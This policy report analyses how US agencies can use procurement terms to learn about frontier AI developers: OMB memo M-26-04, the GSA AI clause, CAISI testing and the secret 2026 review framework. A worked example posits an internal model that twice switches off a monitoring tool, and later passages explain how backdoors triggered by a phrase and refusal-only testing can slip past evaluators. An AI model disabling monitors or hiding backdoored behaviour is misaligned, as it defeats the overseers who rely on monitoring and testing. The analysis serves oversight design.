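- 3 points if the developer lets CAISI give its findings to the contracting officer.

Company A has the better and cheaper product and earns 80 points on quality and price, while Company B earns 75. Both let CAISI test their models before release, but only B makes the two further promises, so B wins by 85 points to 84. Either promise would have raised A's score to 87 and won it the contract. A's sales staff therefore have a reason to ask their safety team for a commitment that no official has demanded.

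Such a factor suits an agency without technical experts, because CAISI does the testing and the agency only has to confirm that it happened. The agency should confirm this with CAISI directly, since CAISI's assessments may not be public. Tillipman notes a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing them while the government put the new executive order into effect. The factor should also refer to the model's developer, not only the company making the offer, which may be a reseller.

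A rival that objects to the factor can file a bid protest, which GAO or the US Court of Federal Claims decides. It must normally protest the terms of a solicitation before offers are due, and GAO has 100 days to rule. The rival can challenge the factor and how the agency applied it, but it might not be able to challenge a classified standard behind the factor. This would matter if agencies started giving credit for taking part in the review of covered frontier models, because the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered using a benchmark that companies cannot see. Tillipman would have CAISI publish the general method and keep only the threat details classified. A losing company could then contest the method, and the test questions would stay secret.

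An informal preference is the easiest condition to undo, since the next contracting officer can leave it out. It is also hard for outsiders to track. These preferences are scattered across thousands of purchases, and although a solicitation may be public, people outside the agency usually don't see how officials scored the offers.

### What each kind of purchase allows

The legal form of the purchase limits what an agency can ask for on any of these routes. An agency buying a commercial product generally starts from the seller's standard terms. Tillipman explains in *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (Washington Technology, 2026) that the agency can ask for more, but the vendor has to agree and will often want something in return. A Lawfare article on GSA's clause lists some of the costs that vendors may pass on, including separate systems, new controls and commitments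 from their own suppliers.

Commercial practice can support a request for information. Frontier developers already publish safety frameworks and test summaries for new models, so an agency that asks for those documents, delivered on time and kept up to date, is asking for little beyond what the market already gets. Ordinary customers receive nothing like notice of a training run, so the agency would probably need a waiver or a statute to require that notice.

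Some AI, such as Microsoft Copilot, arrives as an upgrade to software the agency already uses. The terms of the existing agreement then apply, and the agency would have to reopen the whole deal to change the terms on AI. The terms of an order from a GSA schedule are similarly hard to change.

Tillipman writes that an agency can negotiate transparency terms in a custom contract under Part 15 of the FAR. But officials now need a better reason to choose one. OMB's *Increasing the Acquisition of Commercial Products and Services* (2026) objects that more than two-thirds of contract spending in fiscal 2024 went to non-commercial goods and services. Each agency's senior procurement executive must review and approve any plan to solicit a non-commercial product or service. An agency that wants broad disclosure terms therefore needs high-level approval for a waiver if it buys commercially, or for the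 purchase itself if it doesn't.

Almost every term of an other transaction agreement is negotiable, so the parties also have to agree on how to handle disputes. The Contract Disputes Act, which sets out how to resolve claims under ordinary contracts, doesn't apply to these agreements, as Tillipman notes in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026). Remedies and termination rights therefore exist only if the parties write them in. A Pentagon official who obtains a promise of test reports through such an agreement also has to negotiate a penalty in case the developer doesn't send them.

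Other transaction agreements also leave little public record, as happened with the four frontier AI awards. The Pentagon committed more than $16 billion through prototype agreements in fiscal 2024, but GAO found that the Pentagon did not know how many had led directly to production awards. This secrecy may make a disclosure term more effective, since a company will share more if competitors can't read the contract, but it also keeps Congress from learning whether the term exists.

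When an agency buys through a reseller or integrator, the developer's duties can end up in a contract the agency never signed. For example, the Pentagon has used Claude on classified networks through Palantir's Maven Smart System, so Anthropic's obligations to the Pentagon for that use could depend on Anthropic's commercial contract with Palantir. The problem is worse when the seller is small. Tillipman gives the example of a company whose document-analysis tool is little more than an interface to Claude. GSA's draft clause would have made that company responsible for Anthropic's compliance, although it could neither inspect Anthropic nor force it to comply.

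If a reseller has little leverage over the developer, an agency can ask for a separate agreement between the government and the developer, like the ones CAISI already has. The agency could give credit to any reseller whose underlying model comes from a developer with such an agreement, as in the chatbot example. The reseller then only has to prove that the developer has an agreement, and does not have to police a much larger company.

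### Legal limits on what an agency can demand

An agency's conditions have to relate to what it is buying. Federal procurement law lets an agency include restrictive conditions only to the extent that it needs them or another law authorises them. A requirement to report safety tests of the purchased model easily meets that standard, but a requirement to report on a model that the company will never sell to the government may not.

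Which conditions an agency can connect to a purchase depends largely on how it describes its need. A subscription to a frontier model covers a series of models, because the developer replaces each one within months. An agency with a three-year contract therefore has good reason to ask about the next model, its test results and any change in the safety rules that will govern it. The security of the model weights and serious incidents elsewhere in the company are also relevant to whether the supplier is reliable. The developer's use of AI in its own research is harder to connect to the purchase, unless the agency argues that this research produces the models it will receive.

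Presidents face a similar limit when they impose conditions on all contractors at once under a 1949 law that lets them set policy for economical and efficient purchasing. In 1979 a federal appeals court let President Carter require large contractors to follow his wage and price guidelines, because it found that the requirement was closely enough linked to the cost of what the government bought. In 2022 another appeals court found that the same law probably did not let President Biden require contractors' employees to be vaccinated against Covid-19. A government-wide order to disclose information about frontier models would be easier to defend if it applied to AI suppliers and concerned the models they supply.

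Competition law also limits the conditions an agency can set. Agencies must generally use full and open competition, and a minimum requirement that only one developer can meet comes close to choosing that developer in advance. A rival could protest, and the agency would have to show that it reasonably needed the restriction. Officials must also judge offers by the factors in the solicitation, so they can't mark a company down for refusing a test that the solicitation didn't mention. Protests over other transaction agreements are much harder to bring, because GAO reviews little beyond whether the agency was entitled to use that type of agreement.

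The First Amendment also limits how an agency can use a contract to influence what a company says. In 1996 the Supreme Court held that it protects contractors from losing their contracts in retaliation for speaking on matters of public concern, although the government's interests as a customer may outweigh that protection. In a 2013 case about funding for work against HIV, the Court held that the government may set conditions that define the programme it is paying for, but may not use the money to control speech outside that programme. The First Amendment was also at issue in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon.

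These rulings leave agencies plenty of room to require factual disclosures. An agency can ask for test scores, the date of an incident or the text of a revised safety policy, since a customer has an ordinary interest in such facts. It runs a greater legal risk if it lowers a developer's rating because of the opinions in that policy, or because the company's executives have publicly criticised the government.

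## Terms that make developers disclose information

Two sets of federal terms already require AI vendors to disclose information: an OMB memo from December 2025 on ideological bias in AI, and the GSA clause that took effect in October 2026. OMB wanted unbiased chatbots and GSA wanted to protect agencies' data. Neither was trying to monitor frontier developers. Officials who rely on these terms will learn a fair amount about the product but very little about the company that makes it.

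### The documents OMB tells agencies to request

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government. It sets two principles for the large language models (LLMs) that agencies buy: a model must answer factual questions truthfully, and it must not slant its answers in favour of an ideology. OMB's director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to apply the order. Under this memo, known as M-26-04, every solicitation for an LLM must request four things from the vendor:

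- the acceptable use policy, in which the developer separates appropriate from inappropriate uses of its product;
- a model, system or data card, which is the developer's summary of the essential facts about the model;
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides;
- a way for users to send feedback about biased or untruthful outputs, which can be a general inbox.

An official can learn much about how the developer works only from the card. Vought describes cards as often containing a summary of the training process, the risks the developer found and the model's scores on standard tests. But OMB doesn't require any of that content and accepts a single card, so one with little detail would meet the request as long as the agency could still judge whether the model follows the two principles. Frontier developers usually publish cards for the models they release, so an agency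 that asks for one mostly gets a document it could have downloaded. The feedback channel passes information from federal staff to the vendor.

An agency can ask for more if its planned use calls for it. OMB's longer, optional list includes:

- the system prompts, which are the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything;
- the kinds of output the vendor's filters block;
- the results and methods of its bias tests;
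- any training that took place outside the United States, and in which country;
- any changes the vendor made to satisfy a foreign regulator.

The question about foreign training covers the developer's operations as well as its product, but OMB wants these extra requests to focus on matters directly relevant to the two principles. While a test for political bias clearly qualifies, a test of whether the model can help someone make a pathogen hardly does. An agency that wants results from pathogen tests would do better to rely on M-25-22, the earlier OMB memo, which requires contracts to detail the vendor's own testing.

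OMB advises agencies to avoid requiring vendors to disclose "sensitive technical data" where possible, and gives model weights as its example. The government loses little visibility without the weights, because most agencies couldn't learn anything from them. Each extra copy would also give spies another target. Officials need to know how well the developer protects its weights, and an agency can ask about that without asking for the weights. The broader phrase "sensitive technical data" is a bigger obstacle, because a developer could apply it to almost any unpublished test result.

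Agencies that buy through a reseller will get less information. Vought accepts that what a reseller can provide depends on the developer's cooperation, and tells agencies to allow for this when they apply the memo. A reseller with no special relationship with the developer can probably offer only what the developer has already published.

The memo covers solicitations issued after December 11, 2025. Agencies should also add its requirements to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before they use an option to extend. OMB encourages agencies to follow the memo for national security systems but doesn't require it. The memo exempts models that agencies obtain under a free open-source licence. It expires in December 2027, two years after its issue, unless OMB extends it.

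A footnote in the memo lets agencies use the disclosures more broadly than the main text allows when comparing offers, provided that the solicitation includes a suitable evaluation factor. So an agency could give a better rating to a vendor whose card reports tests for dangerous capabilities, even though those tests have nothing to do with political neutrality.

### Three versions of the GSA clause

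GSA turned part of OMB's policy into contract language in clause 552.239-7001. It published a first draft on March 6, 2026, a rewritten draft on June 17 and the final text at the end of September. GSA meant the clause for its government-wide contracts, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, so the same wording would reach many agencies.

| | March 6 draft | June 17 draft | Final text, effective October 19 |
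|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | Contracts under which an LLM processes government data, except where the LLM is part of a common commercial product or incidental to the purchase | Purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data, including AI document and productivity tools. Generally excludes a contractor's internal AI |
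| Disclosure | All AI systems used on the contract, within 30 days of award. Existing commercial documentation on request | All LLMs and the companies behind them, within 120 days of starting work unless the contract sets a date. Documentation on request, but no source code, weights or trade secrets | Evidence of compliance, including subcontractors' attestations and records of due diligence. Summaries of the steps an AI agent takes, where the system records them |
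| Notice of model changes | Within seven days of identifying a change that materially weakens the product. Reasonable efforts to give 30 days' access to a major successor model, or 15 days' to a minor one | Crowell & Moring list no change | The same periods. Five business days to pass on another provider's notice that it is retiring a model |
| Flowdown | The contractor answers for every "service provider" | Four companion clauses, for developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Subcontractors that handle government data |
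| Remedies | Suspension until the vendor fixes the problem. Uncapped decommissioning costs after termination for breach of the bias principles | The same right to suspend. Written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination, and a cap on costs | Suspension at any time. Costs capped at 25% of the affected order |

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), had the broadest documentation requirement. It required contractors to supply, on request, system cards, their methods of testing for bias, the system's known limitations and any other information the government needed to evaluate "performance, risks, and effectiveness". An official could have used the word "risks" to ask about almost any hazard in the product. But the requirement covered only "existing commercial documentation or disclosures", and a developer could have argued that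 this excluded its internal safety reports because no commercial customer receives them.

In that draft GSA also promised not to disclose a contractor's confidential documents unless the law required it, which gives a developer some reason to be candid. GSA let the parties to an individual order agree to revise the rules on model changes, so an agency could have asked for earlier or fuller notice, and a vendor could have asked to give less.

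The June draft required contractors to disclose less. GSA exempted source code, model weights and trade secrets, whereas OMB had only advised agencies to avoid demanding sensitive data. A developer might well have claimed that its unpublished test results were trade secrets. The 120-day deadline appears in PolicyRisk's *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations* (2026), a summary by a service that tracks federal rules. Under that deadline, an agency might have used a product for four months before learning which models it contained.

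Yet only the June version included duties written specifically for developers. In it, GSA defined an "LLM Developer" as the entity that designs, trains or makes available the underlying model, and wrote a companion clause for such companies. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) pointed out in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the requirements would reach developers that were not party to the prime contract. A frontier developer that sold only through a cloud company would therefore have owed duties under the clause. GSA deleted the developer's role from the final text.

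### What the final clause requires

The seven-day notice of material changes to the model is the most useful disclosure in the clause. According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), the notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and the negative effects found. Officials therefore get some of the developer's own test evidence soon after the developer has it.

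The notice requirement has two weaknesses. The seven days run from when the contractor identifies the change, so a contractor that tests less has less to report. The requirement also covers only changes for the worse. If an update made a model much better at breaking into computer systems but left its guardrails unchanged, the contractor would not have to report it, although officials would very much want to know.

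The 72-hour notice covers only material violations of the clause. Training a commercial model on an agency's files would presumably count, but the theft of a different model's weights from the developer's servers probably would not.

According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the prime contractor must pass the clause down to subcontractors that both handle government data and design, develop, deploy or operate the model. A developer whose model runs on a cloud company's servers can therefore fall outside the clause.

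Will reports that the exclusion for a contractor's internal AI doesn't cover tools that the contracting officer identifies, so an agency could try to identify some internal AI to bring it under the contract's terms. That might work for a consultancy that uses a chatbot to analyse an agency's records, but it would be hard to justify for a frontier developer's use of AI in its own research, which involves no government data.

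The clause also overrides a vendor's terms of service where they conflict, so a developer can't avoid the seven-day notice by pointing to standard terms that let it change models whenever it likes. The government also has the right to run automated assessments, which it could use to find a weakness the vendor failed to report.

The clause will reach existing contracts slowly because contracting officers may add it to them but don't have to. GSA planned to put it into its schedule contracts through an update on November 6. Since the clause is a class deviation, GSA can rescind it without formal rulemaking.

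### Why GSA narrowed the text

The March draft drew immediate criticism. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) lists the main complaints: its broad scope, its ban on foreign AI components, the unlimited licence it gave the government and GSA's use of an informal process. GSA extended the comment period, postponed the clause and published the June draft in the Federal Register. That draft received more than 75 comments.

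Many objections to the June draft concerned open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026), which represents government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but called the flowdown to open-weight developers unworkable. A developer that posts its weights online may not know that a contractor has built them into a federal product, and it has no contract with that contractor under which it could accept a duty. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, found that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections, including to the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

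Industry disagreed about who the obligations should apply to. BSA, a trade association of software companies, asked GSA to limit the clause to LLM developers. It argued that companies delivering a product built on someone else's model would probably be unable to comply. Nvidia, which publishes open-weight models, wanted the obligations to apply to whoever handles the government's data, regardless of who developed the model. GSA adopted Nvidia's approach.

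Nvidia's principle suits most of the clause. A company that never receives an agency's files can't leak them, train on them or fail to delete them, so data-protection duties would only burden it. The principle doesn't suit the seven-day notice, which concerns how a model behaves. The developer is usually the first to know that an update has weakened a model's guardrails, whether or not it handles anyone's data. BSA's proposal would have given the government a better view of developers, even though BSA wanted to spare its members a burden. GSA could have combined the two by applying the data terms to whoever holds the data and the model-change terms to whoever trains the model, with a possible exemption for open-weight developers.

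GSA also heard from people who wanted a stronger clause. One of them, who wrote the Lawfare article, spent the summer asking what "government usage context" meant. The drafts didn't define the phrase, though it helped determine which information about the government's work the clause protected. An AI company can learn a good deal about an agency's priorities from the pattern of the agency's queries, even if the company never keeps a document. The final text defines the phrase in a way that resembles a test the procurement scholar Tillipman proposed at GSA's listening session in July.

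This was a demand for better protection of the government's secrets, and the Lawfare article explicitly contrasted it with the national debate on frontier safety. GSA's title for the June draft gave commenters little reason to ask instead for more information about developers, since it described a clause on the "Basic Safeguarding of Data".

GSA also depends on the companies that objected. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement says in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026) that its members account for a significant percentage of sales through GSA contracts. A GSA spokesperson said the agency had tried to reduce "duplicative compliance burdens" and make the clause more commercially workable. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that the final text includes changes some industry groups had requested. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports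 that some of the earlier critics were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

GSA conceded some points but tightened other terms after the June draft. The draft exempted LLMs in common commercial products such as word processors, while the final text expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools. The final text also lets the government suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had addressed performance problems.

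### A worked example of a model change

Suppose an agency buys an assistant for its staff directly from a frontier developer. The assistant runs on Model A, which the developer plans to replace with Model B, a major new version, on March 31, 2027. The developer also has Model C, a more capable model that only its own researchers use.

The developer must make reasonable efforts to give the agency 30 days with Model B before the switch, so staff should have access by March 1. They can then run the same tasks through both models and compare the results. Zava warns that a buyer without its own tests gains little from this period. Such an agency will probably miss any problems with Model B.

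On April 12 the developer's testers find that Model B refuses 88% of the dangerous requests in a test set, while Model A refused 97%. The developer has until April 19 to report this and describe how it ran the test. By then federal staff may have been using Model B for 19 days. The agency can suspend the assistant, ask for a fix or accept the risk. Had the testers found the problem on March 20, the notice would have been due on March 27, four days before the switch to Model B. Whether the agency is warned before the switch therefore depends on when the developer chooses to test.

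In the same week, the testers find that Model C refuses only 70% of the dangerous requests and has twice switched off a monitoring tool while writing code for the company. The developer doesn't have to tell the agency about either finding, because Model C isn't part of the contract and the clause doesn't cover internal use, so the agency doesn't hear about them on April 19 or later.

If the developer later offers Model C as the replacement for Model B, the agency would get 30 days' access and a notice of any remaining material weakness. But if the developer had repaired the guardrails first, nobody would have to tell the agency that a model with weak safeguards had worked on the company's own code for months. That code may include the training software for the next model the agency receives.

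Now suppose the agency buys the same assistant from an integrator, which gets the model through a cloud company. The developer announces on Friday, January 29 that it will retire Model A on March 31. That is 61 days' notice, the same as Anthropic gave in September 2026 when it announced the retirement of a Claude Sonnet model. The integrator has five business days to pass the notice on, so the agency may not hear until February 5, 54 days before the retirement. The integrator must make best efforts to provide access to Model B once it becomes available.

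This arrangement works reasonably well for retirement dates, which developers announce publicly, but badly for the test result of April 12. If the developer never handles the agency's data, it has no duty under the clause to tell the integrator. The integrator's seven days start only when it identifies the change, perhaps from the developer's published card or a customer complaint. The agency might hear weeks later than a direct buyer, or not at all.

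### Scores on the seven information items

The table gives each term a score from 0 to 2 on each of the seven information items. A term scores 0 if it gives the government no useful information, 1 if it gives partial information, usually about the product on sale, and 2 if it gives reliable knowledge of what the developer is doing. The scores are for contracts in which the agency buys directly from the developer.

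| Information item | M-26-04 | Final GSA clause |
|---|---|---|
| New training runs and their scale | 0. A card may summarise training that has already finished | 0 |
| Capabilities of unreleased models | 0 | 0. The agency gets early access to a successor model, which other customers often have already |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 1. Scores in the card, and bias tests if the agency asks | 1. The evaluation behind a seven-day notice |
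| Use of models inside the company | 0 | 0. Generally outside the clause |
| Security of model weights | 0 | 0. The security terms protect government data |
| Incidents, including those away from government systems | 0. Feedback goes from the agency to the vendor | 1. Material violations of the clause only |
| Changes in the developer's safety rules | 1. The acceptable use policy at the time of purchase | 1. Only changes that materially weaken the delivered product |

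M-26-04 scores 2 out of a possible 14 and the GSA clause scores 3. Neither gets a 2 on any item. An agency that applies both still gets partial information on only three items, because the GSA clause scores on every item that M-26-04 does. If an agency buys through an integrator, the GSA clause's score could fall to 1, because the agency may never see the developer's test results or learn that the guardrails have changed.

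The terms scored low partly because they have other purposes. A full score would require terms about the company, but both documents concern a product. The March draft would have scored slightly better on safety tests because it included a request for information on risks, but it too covered only systems that the contractor used on the contract.

### Wording that would reach the developer

An agency could get much more with a short addition to the GSA clause. It might read:

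> The contractor shall give the contracting officer a safety report on each general-purpose model, on sale or not, that it has trained and that is more capable than the model supplied under this contract. The report is due within 30 days of the model's first use inside the company. The contractor shall also report any change to its safety framework within seven days. A contractor that did not train the supplied model shall obtain the developer's written agreement to send these reports directly to the government.

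In the worked example, this term would have required a report on Model C within 30 days of the researchers' first use of it. The agency would probably have learned about the weak guardrails long before Model C or its successors reached federal staff. The term would raise the scores for unreleased models, safety tests and changes in safety rules. The agency would also learn that the company was using a stronger model internally, though not how much work the company had handed over to that model.

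The addition requires a report on every such model because a duty to share only existing documents, as in the March draft, would encourage developers to write fewer of them. A developer could still write a short and uninformative report, so the contract should list the minimum contents, such as the tests for dangerous capabilities, their results and any safeguards the developer has not yet put in place.

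Developers will object that reports on unreleased models are trade secrets. GSA responded in June by exempting trade secrets altogether, but its March promise of confidentiality is a better approach. The government can accept the reports, strictly limit who reads them, and send them to CAISI, whose staff can interpret them. Weights and source code can stay exempt, because officials don't need them to read a safety report.

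The term also has to relate to what the agency is buying. Model C easily meets this requirement, since a multi-year subscriber will probably receive a descendant of it. An agency that expects a protest could limit the term to models the developer may supply or may use to build what it supplies. Advance notice of training runs would be harder to justify as a term of purchase, and the proposed wording leaves it out.

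Few agencies could get this term added on their own, because sellers of commercial products would have to agree to it or the agency would need a waiver. GSA is in a better position because it could add the term to every new order at once, though it still has to put the clause through formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment.

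## Terms that give the government access to test models

A safety report contains only what the developer chose to investigate and write down. Officials can check it by testing the model themselves or having specialists test it, and a contract can give them the access they need.

### Four moments for testing

The government can test a model before the developer releases it, before awarding a contract, before putting the model on a government system, or while staff are using it. The timing determines which of the seven information items officials can learn about.

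| Moment | Usual tester | What officials can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | CAISI or a security agency | Capabilities of an unreleased model (item 2), and whether the developer's safety tests hold up (item 3) |
| Before award | The buying agency | Whether the developer's published test results hold up for the product on offer (item 3) |
| Before deployment on a government system | The agency and the cloud company hosting the model | Whether those results hold up for the exact version that staff will use (item 3) |
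| During use | The agency's staff and software | Failures on the agency's own systems (part of item 6), and weaker guardrails that may point to a change in the developer's safety rules (part of item 7) |

Testing a model doesn't show officials what training runs are under way, how the company uses its models internally or how secure its weights are. Testers see only a finished model's answers to prompts, which contain nothing reliable about the company's servers or staff. Testing gives officials advance warning only if it happens before release, so an agency that buys a product already on general sale gets none.

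### Testing by the customer

The best-documented case is the Pentagon's testing of Claude before operational use, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described in August 2026 from evidence the government did not dispute. Anthropic supplied each new model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. The Pentagon and the cloud companies then ran security tests and their own evaluations. Evaluators gave the model prompts that imitated real tasks and compared its behaviour with baseline results and human answers. During testing, Anthropic only responded to feedback.

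These tests were informative because a model on the Pentagon's systems doesn't change after delivery. Anthropic could not patch Claude like ordinary software, and each new version was a newly trained model that had to go through the tests again. An agency whose staff use a chatbot on the developer's own servers has less assurance and has to repeat its tests regularly, because the developer can replace the underlying model overnight.

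Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, had warned that Claude might degrade over time or contain hidden biases and backdoors. The court observed that the Pentagon had not discussed in its record why its tests would miss such problems. Testing before deployment addresses degradation well, since a model that can't change after testing won't degrade. It is less effective against backdoors. Someone working for a developer could train a model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, and testers who never typed that phrase would see nothing wrong.

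Testers can also miss rare failures. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 10,000. Testers who send 1,000 prompts have about a 10% chance of seeing such an answer, and they would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance. If federal staff then send the model 100,000 prompts a day, they will get about ten dangerous answers daily.

Agencies therefore have to keep monitoring a model after they deploy it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its staff's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix this. A trial on the agency's real tasks would probably have revealed the problem before staff relied on the tool.

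On classified systems, the developer can't do this monitoring. Anthropic could see neither the Pentagon's prompts nor the risk scores that the government version of Claude recorded for them. The Pentagon therefore had evidence about Claude's behaviour that the company lacked.

GSA's clause gives other agencies some of the same powers. In an automated assessment, software typically sends the model a set of prompts and scores the answers. An agency that finds a fault can suspend the model without first proving a breach of contract. But the agency can test only what it has bought, presumably through the same interface its staff use.

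### Testing by specialists

CAISI is one of the few agencies able to judge whether a model can carry out a serious cyberattack, and it gets access to developers' models through agreements with them. It announced the first two agreements in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. By May 5, 2026, when it announced three more, it had completed 40 or more evaluations, about two a month, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased.

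NIST's May announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, states that developers frequently provide CAISI with models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and the tests can run in classified settings. CAISI can also test a model after release.

CAISI's findings can affect a purchase only if the buyer sees them. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes a March 2026 memorandum under which CAISI offers GSA help with methods, including guidelines for tests before deployment and tools for measuring performance afterwards. It doesn't mention giving GSA the results of CAISI's tests on unreleased models.

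In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. CAISI was still expected to test models internally. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), written that month, credits CAISI with a leading role in publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones.

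That public work has at least partly resumed. By mid-August CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute had published a joint evaluation of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and CAISI later assessed another Chinese model, GLM-5.3. The Kimi K3 report also covers American models, which NIST tested with their system-level safeguards off. Buyers can therefore learn something about American models from that report, but they can't count on finding a public assessment of the model they plan to buy.

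CAISI's position is less secure than its testing record suggests. In an August letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, cited reports that the White House had ousted two of CAISI's leaders and that CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements. An agency that names CAISI in a three-year contract should allow for the possibility that CAISI won't be able to do the work.

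### The executive order of June 2, 2026

The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a second testing channel, led by security officials. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for developers. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role.

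The benchmark measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities. Officials set the threshold for a covered frontier model, and the NSA's director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA before designating a model as covered. Officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see them.

Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model under development is covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. It can also help officials choose "trusted partners", who get the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

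The order leaves two gaps. The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so the order would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking. The order also sets no testing date for a model that a developer keeps for its own staff, because the 30 days run up to the model's planned release to other trusted partners. In a staged launch like that of Mythos, officials could finish testing before any outside company had the model. But Model C, the internal research model in the previous section's example, could run inside the company for a year without the order prompting a test.

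An earlier draft had a 90-day window. According to Tillipman, the White House called off a signing ceremony hours before it was due, reportedly after calls from technology leaders, amid concern that voluntary review could turn into licensing. The president signed the order twelve days later, with the shorter window and a disclaimer that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing a model.

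The disclaimer doesn't mention what agencies buy. Section 5 also preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including the power to set requirements for their own purchases. If an agency refuses to buy an untested model, the developer can still release it to everyone else.

### The framework since the August 1 deadline

On August 3 a White House official said that the framework had been finished on time, but the administration would not reveal its contents, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported. The next day officials presented it to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. They did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so outsiders depend on what people familiar with the meetings told reporters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*,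 give these main terms:

- A covered model is closed, meaning that the developer doesn't publish its weights. It has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but the framework clearly defines neither of those terms.
- The review lasts up to 30 days. Officials keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit employees' access.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, instead of a single office.
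- Companies should submit models that are as close to launch as possible.

The term "national security risks" could cover more than the cyber capabilities in the June order. But the framework excludes open models, including the Chinese open-weight models that worry officials in Washington.

Nolan thinks the limit on employees' access may apply to the company's own staff. If so, it would briefly restrict the company's internal use of the model, which the government can't observe through testing. But companies submit models close to launch, so their researchers may already have used them for months.

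The government began reviewing models before the framework was ready. By July 10, it had approved the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models before their wide release, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). Companies cooperate to stay in the government's "good graces", a source told Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). They had seen the effects of official disapproval in June, when the government temporarily barred foreign users from two Anthropic models.

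The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Sources told Axios that month that companies still didn't know how to start the process or who would review their models (*Scoop*, 2026). One said the definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling companies they would know one when they made it. On September 29, six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety practices, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as voluntary commitments.

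A developer can also change its mind about voluntary access. In September Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1, although it gave similar American organisations access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. By December the institute had tested a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2. A contract would prevent a developer from deciding again for each model whether to give access.

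### The argument over a secret standard

Defenders of the secrecy cite national security and say the framework will keep changing, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). The case for secrecy is strongest for the test questions. A company that knew the prompts and the scoring could train its model to get the result it wanted, and a hostile government could learn which attacks worry the NSA most. Tillipman agrees that the test questions should stay confidential.

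She objects to keeping the standard itself secret, because a decision based on secret criteria could shape the market before any court has examined it. She proposes instead that CAISI publish the standards and accredited outside assessors run the tests, so that no single institution gets early access to every powerful model.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, made a similar distinction, telling The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works".

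Tillipman and Chilson are right about the procedure, because instructions for submitting a model wouldn't help anyone carry out a cyberattack. Companies that haven't seen the instructions may not volunteer, and Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports this concern in the industry. Secrecy also makes the framework hard to use in a contract, because a contracting officer can't hold a supplier to a document that the supplier wasn't allowed to copy.

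The case for keeping the threshold secret is stronger, because publishing it would show an adversary how capable a model has to be before the NSA worries. But agencies don't need to know the threshold to make testing a condition of purchase. They can ask whether the developer submitted its model, regardless of whether the NSA's director designated it as covered. Tillipman compares the designation to a risk label, so requiring a covered model would mean requiring one with dangerous hacking skills.

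### What tests can miss

A tester using the ordinary interface can't easily tell whether a model is unable to do something dangerous or is only refusing to. Suppose Models X and Y each refuse 97% of requests for code that exploits a software flaw. When they answer, X's code works 5% of the time and Y's works 60% of the time. The two would look equally safe on a test that counts refusals, but an attacker who made 1,000 requests would get about 30 answers from each, including one or two working exploits from X and about 18 from Y.

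CAISI can avoid this problem because developers give it models with reduced safeguards. Deeper access would let testers read the reasoning a model produces before it answers, retrain it to look for hidden abilities, or examine its internal activity. NIST's announcement mentions none of these methods. Developers have more reason to refuse this deeper access because it could reveal how they built their models.

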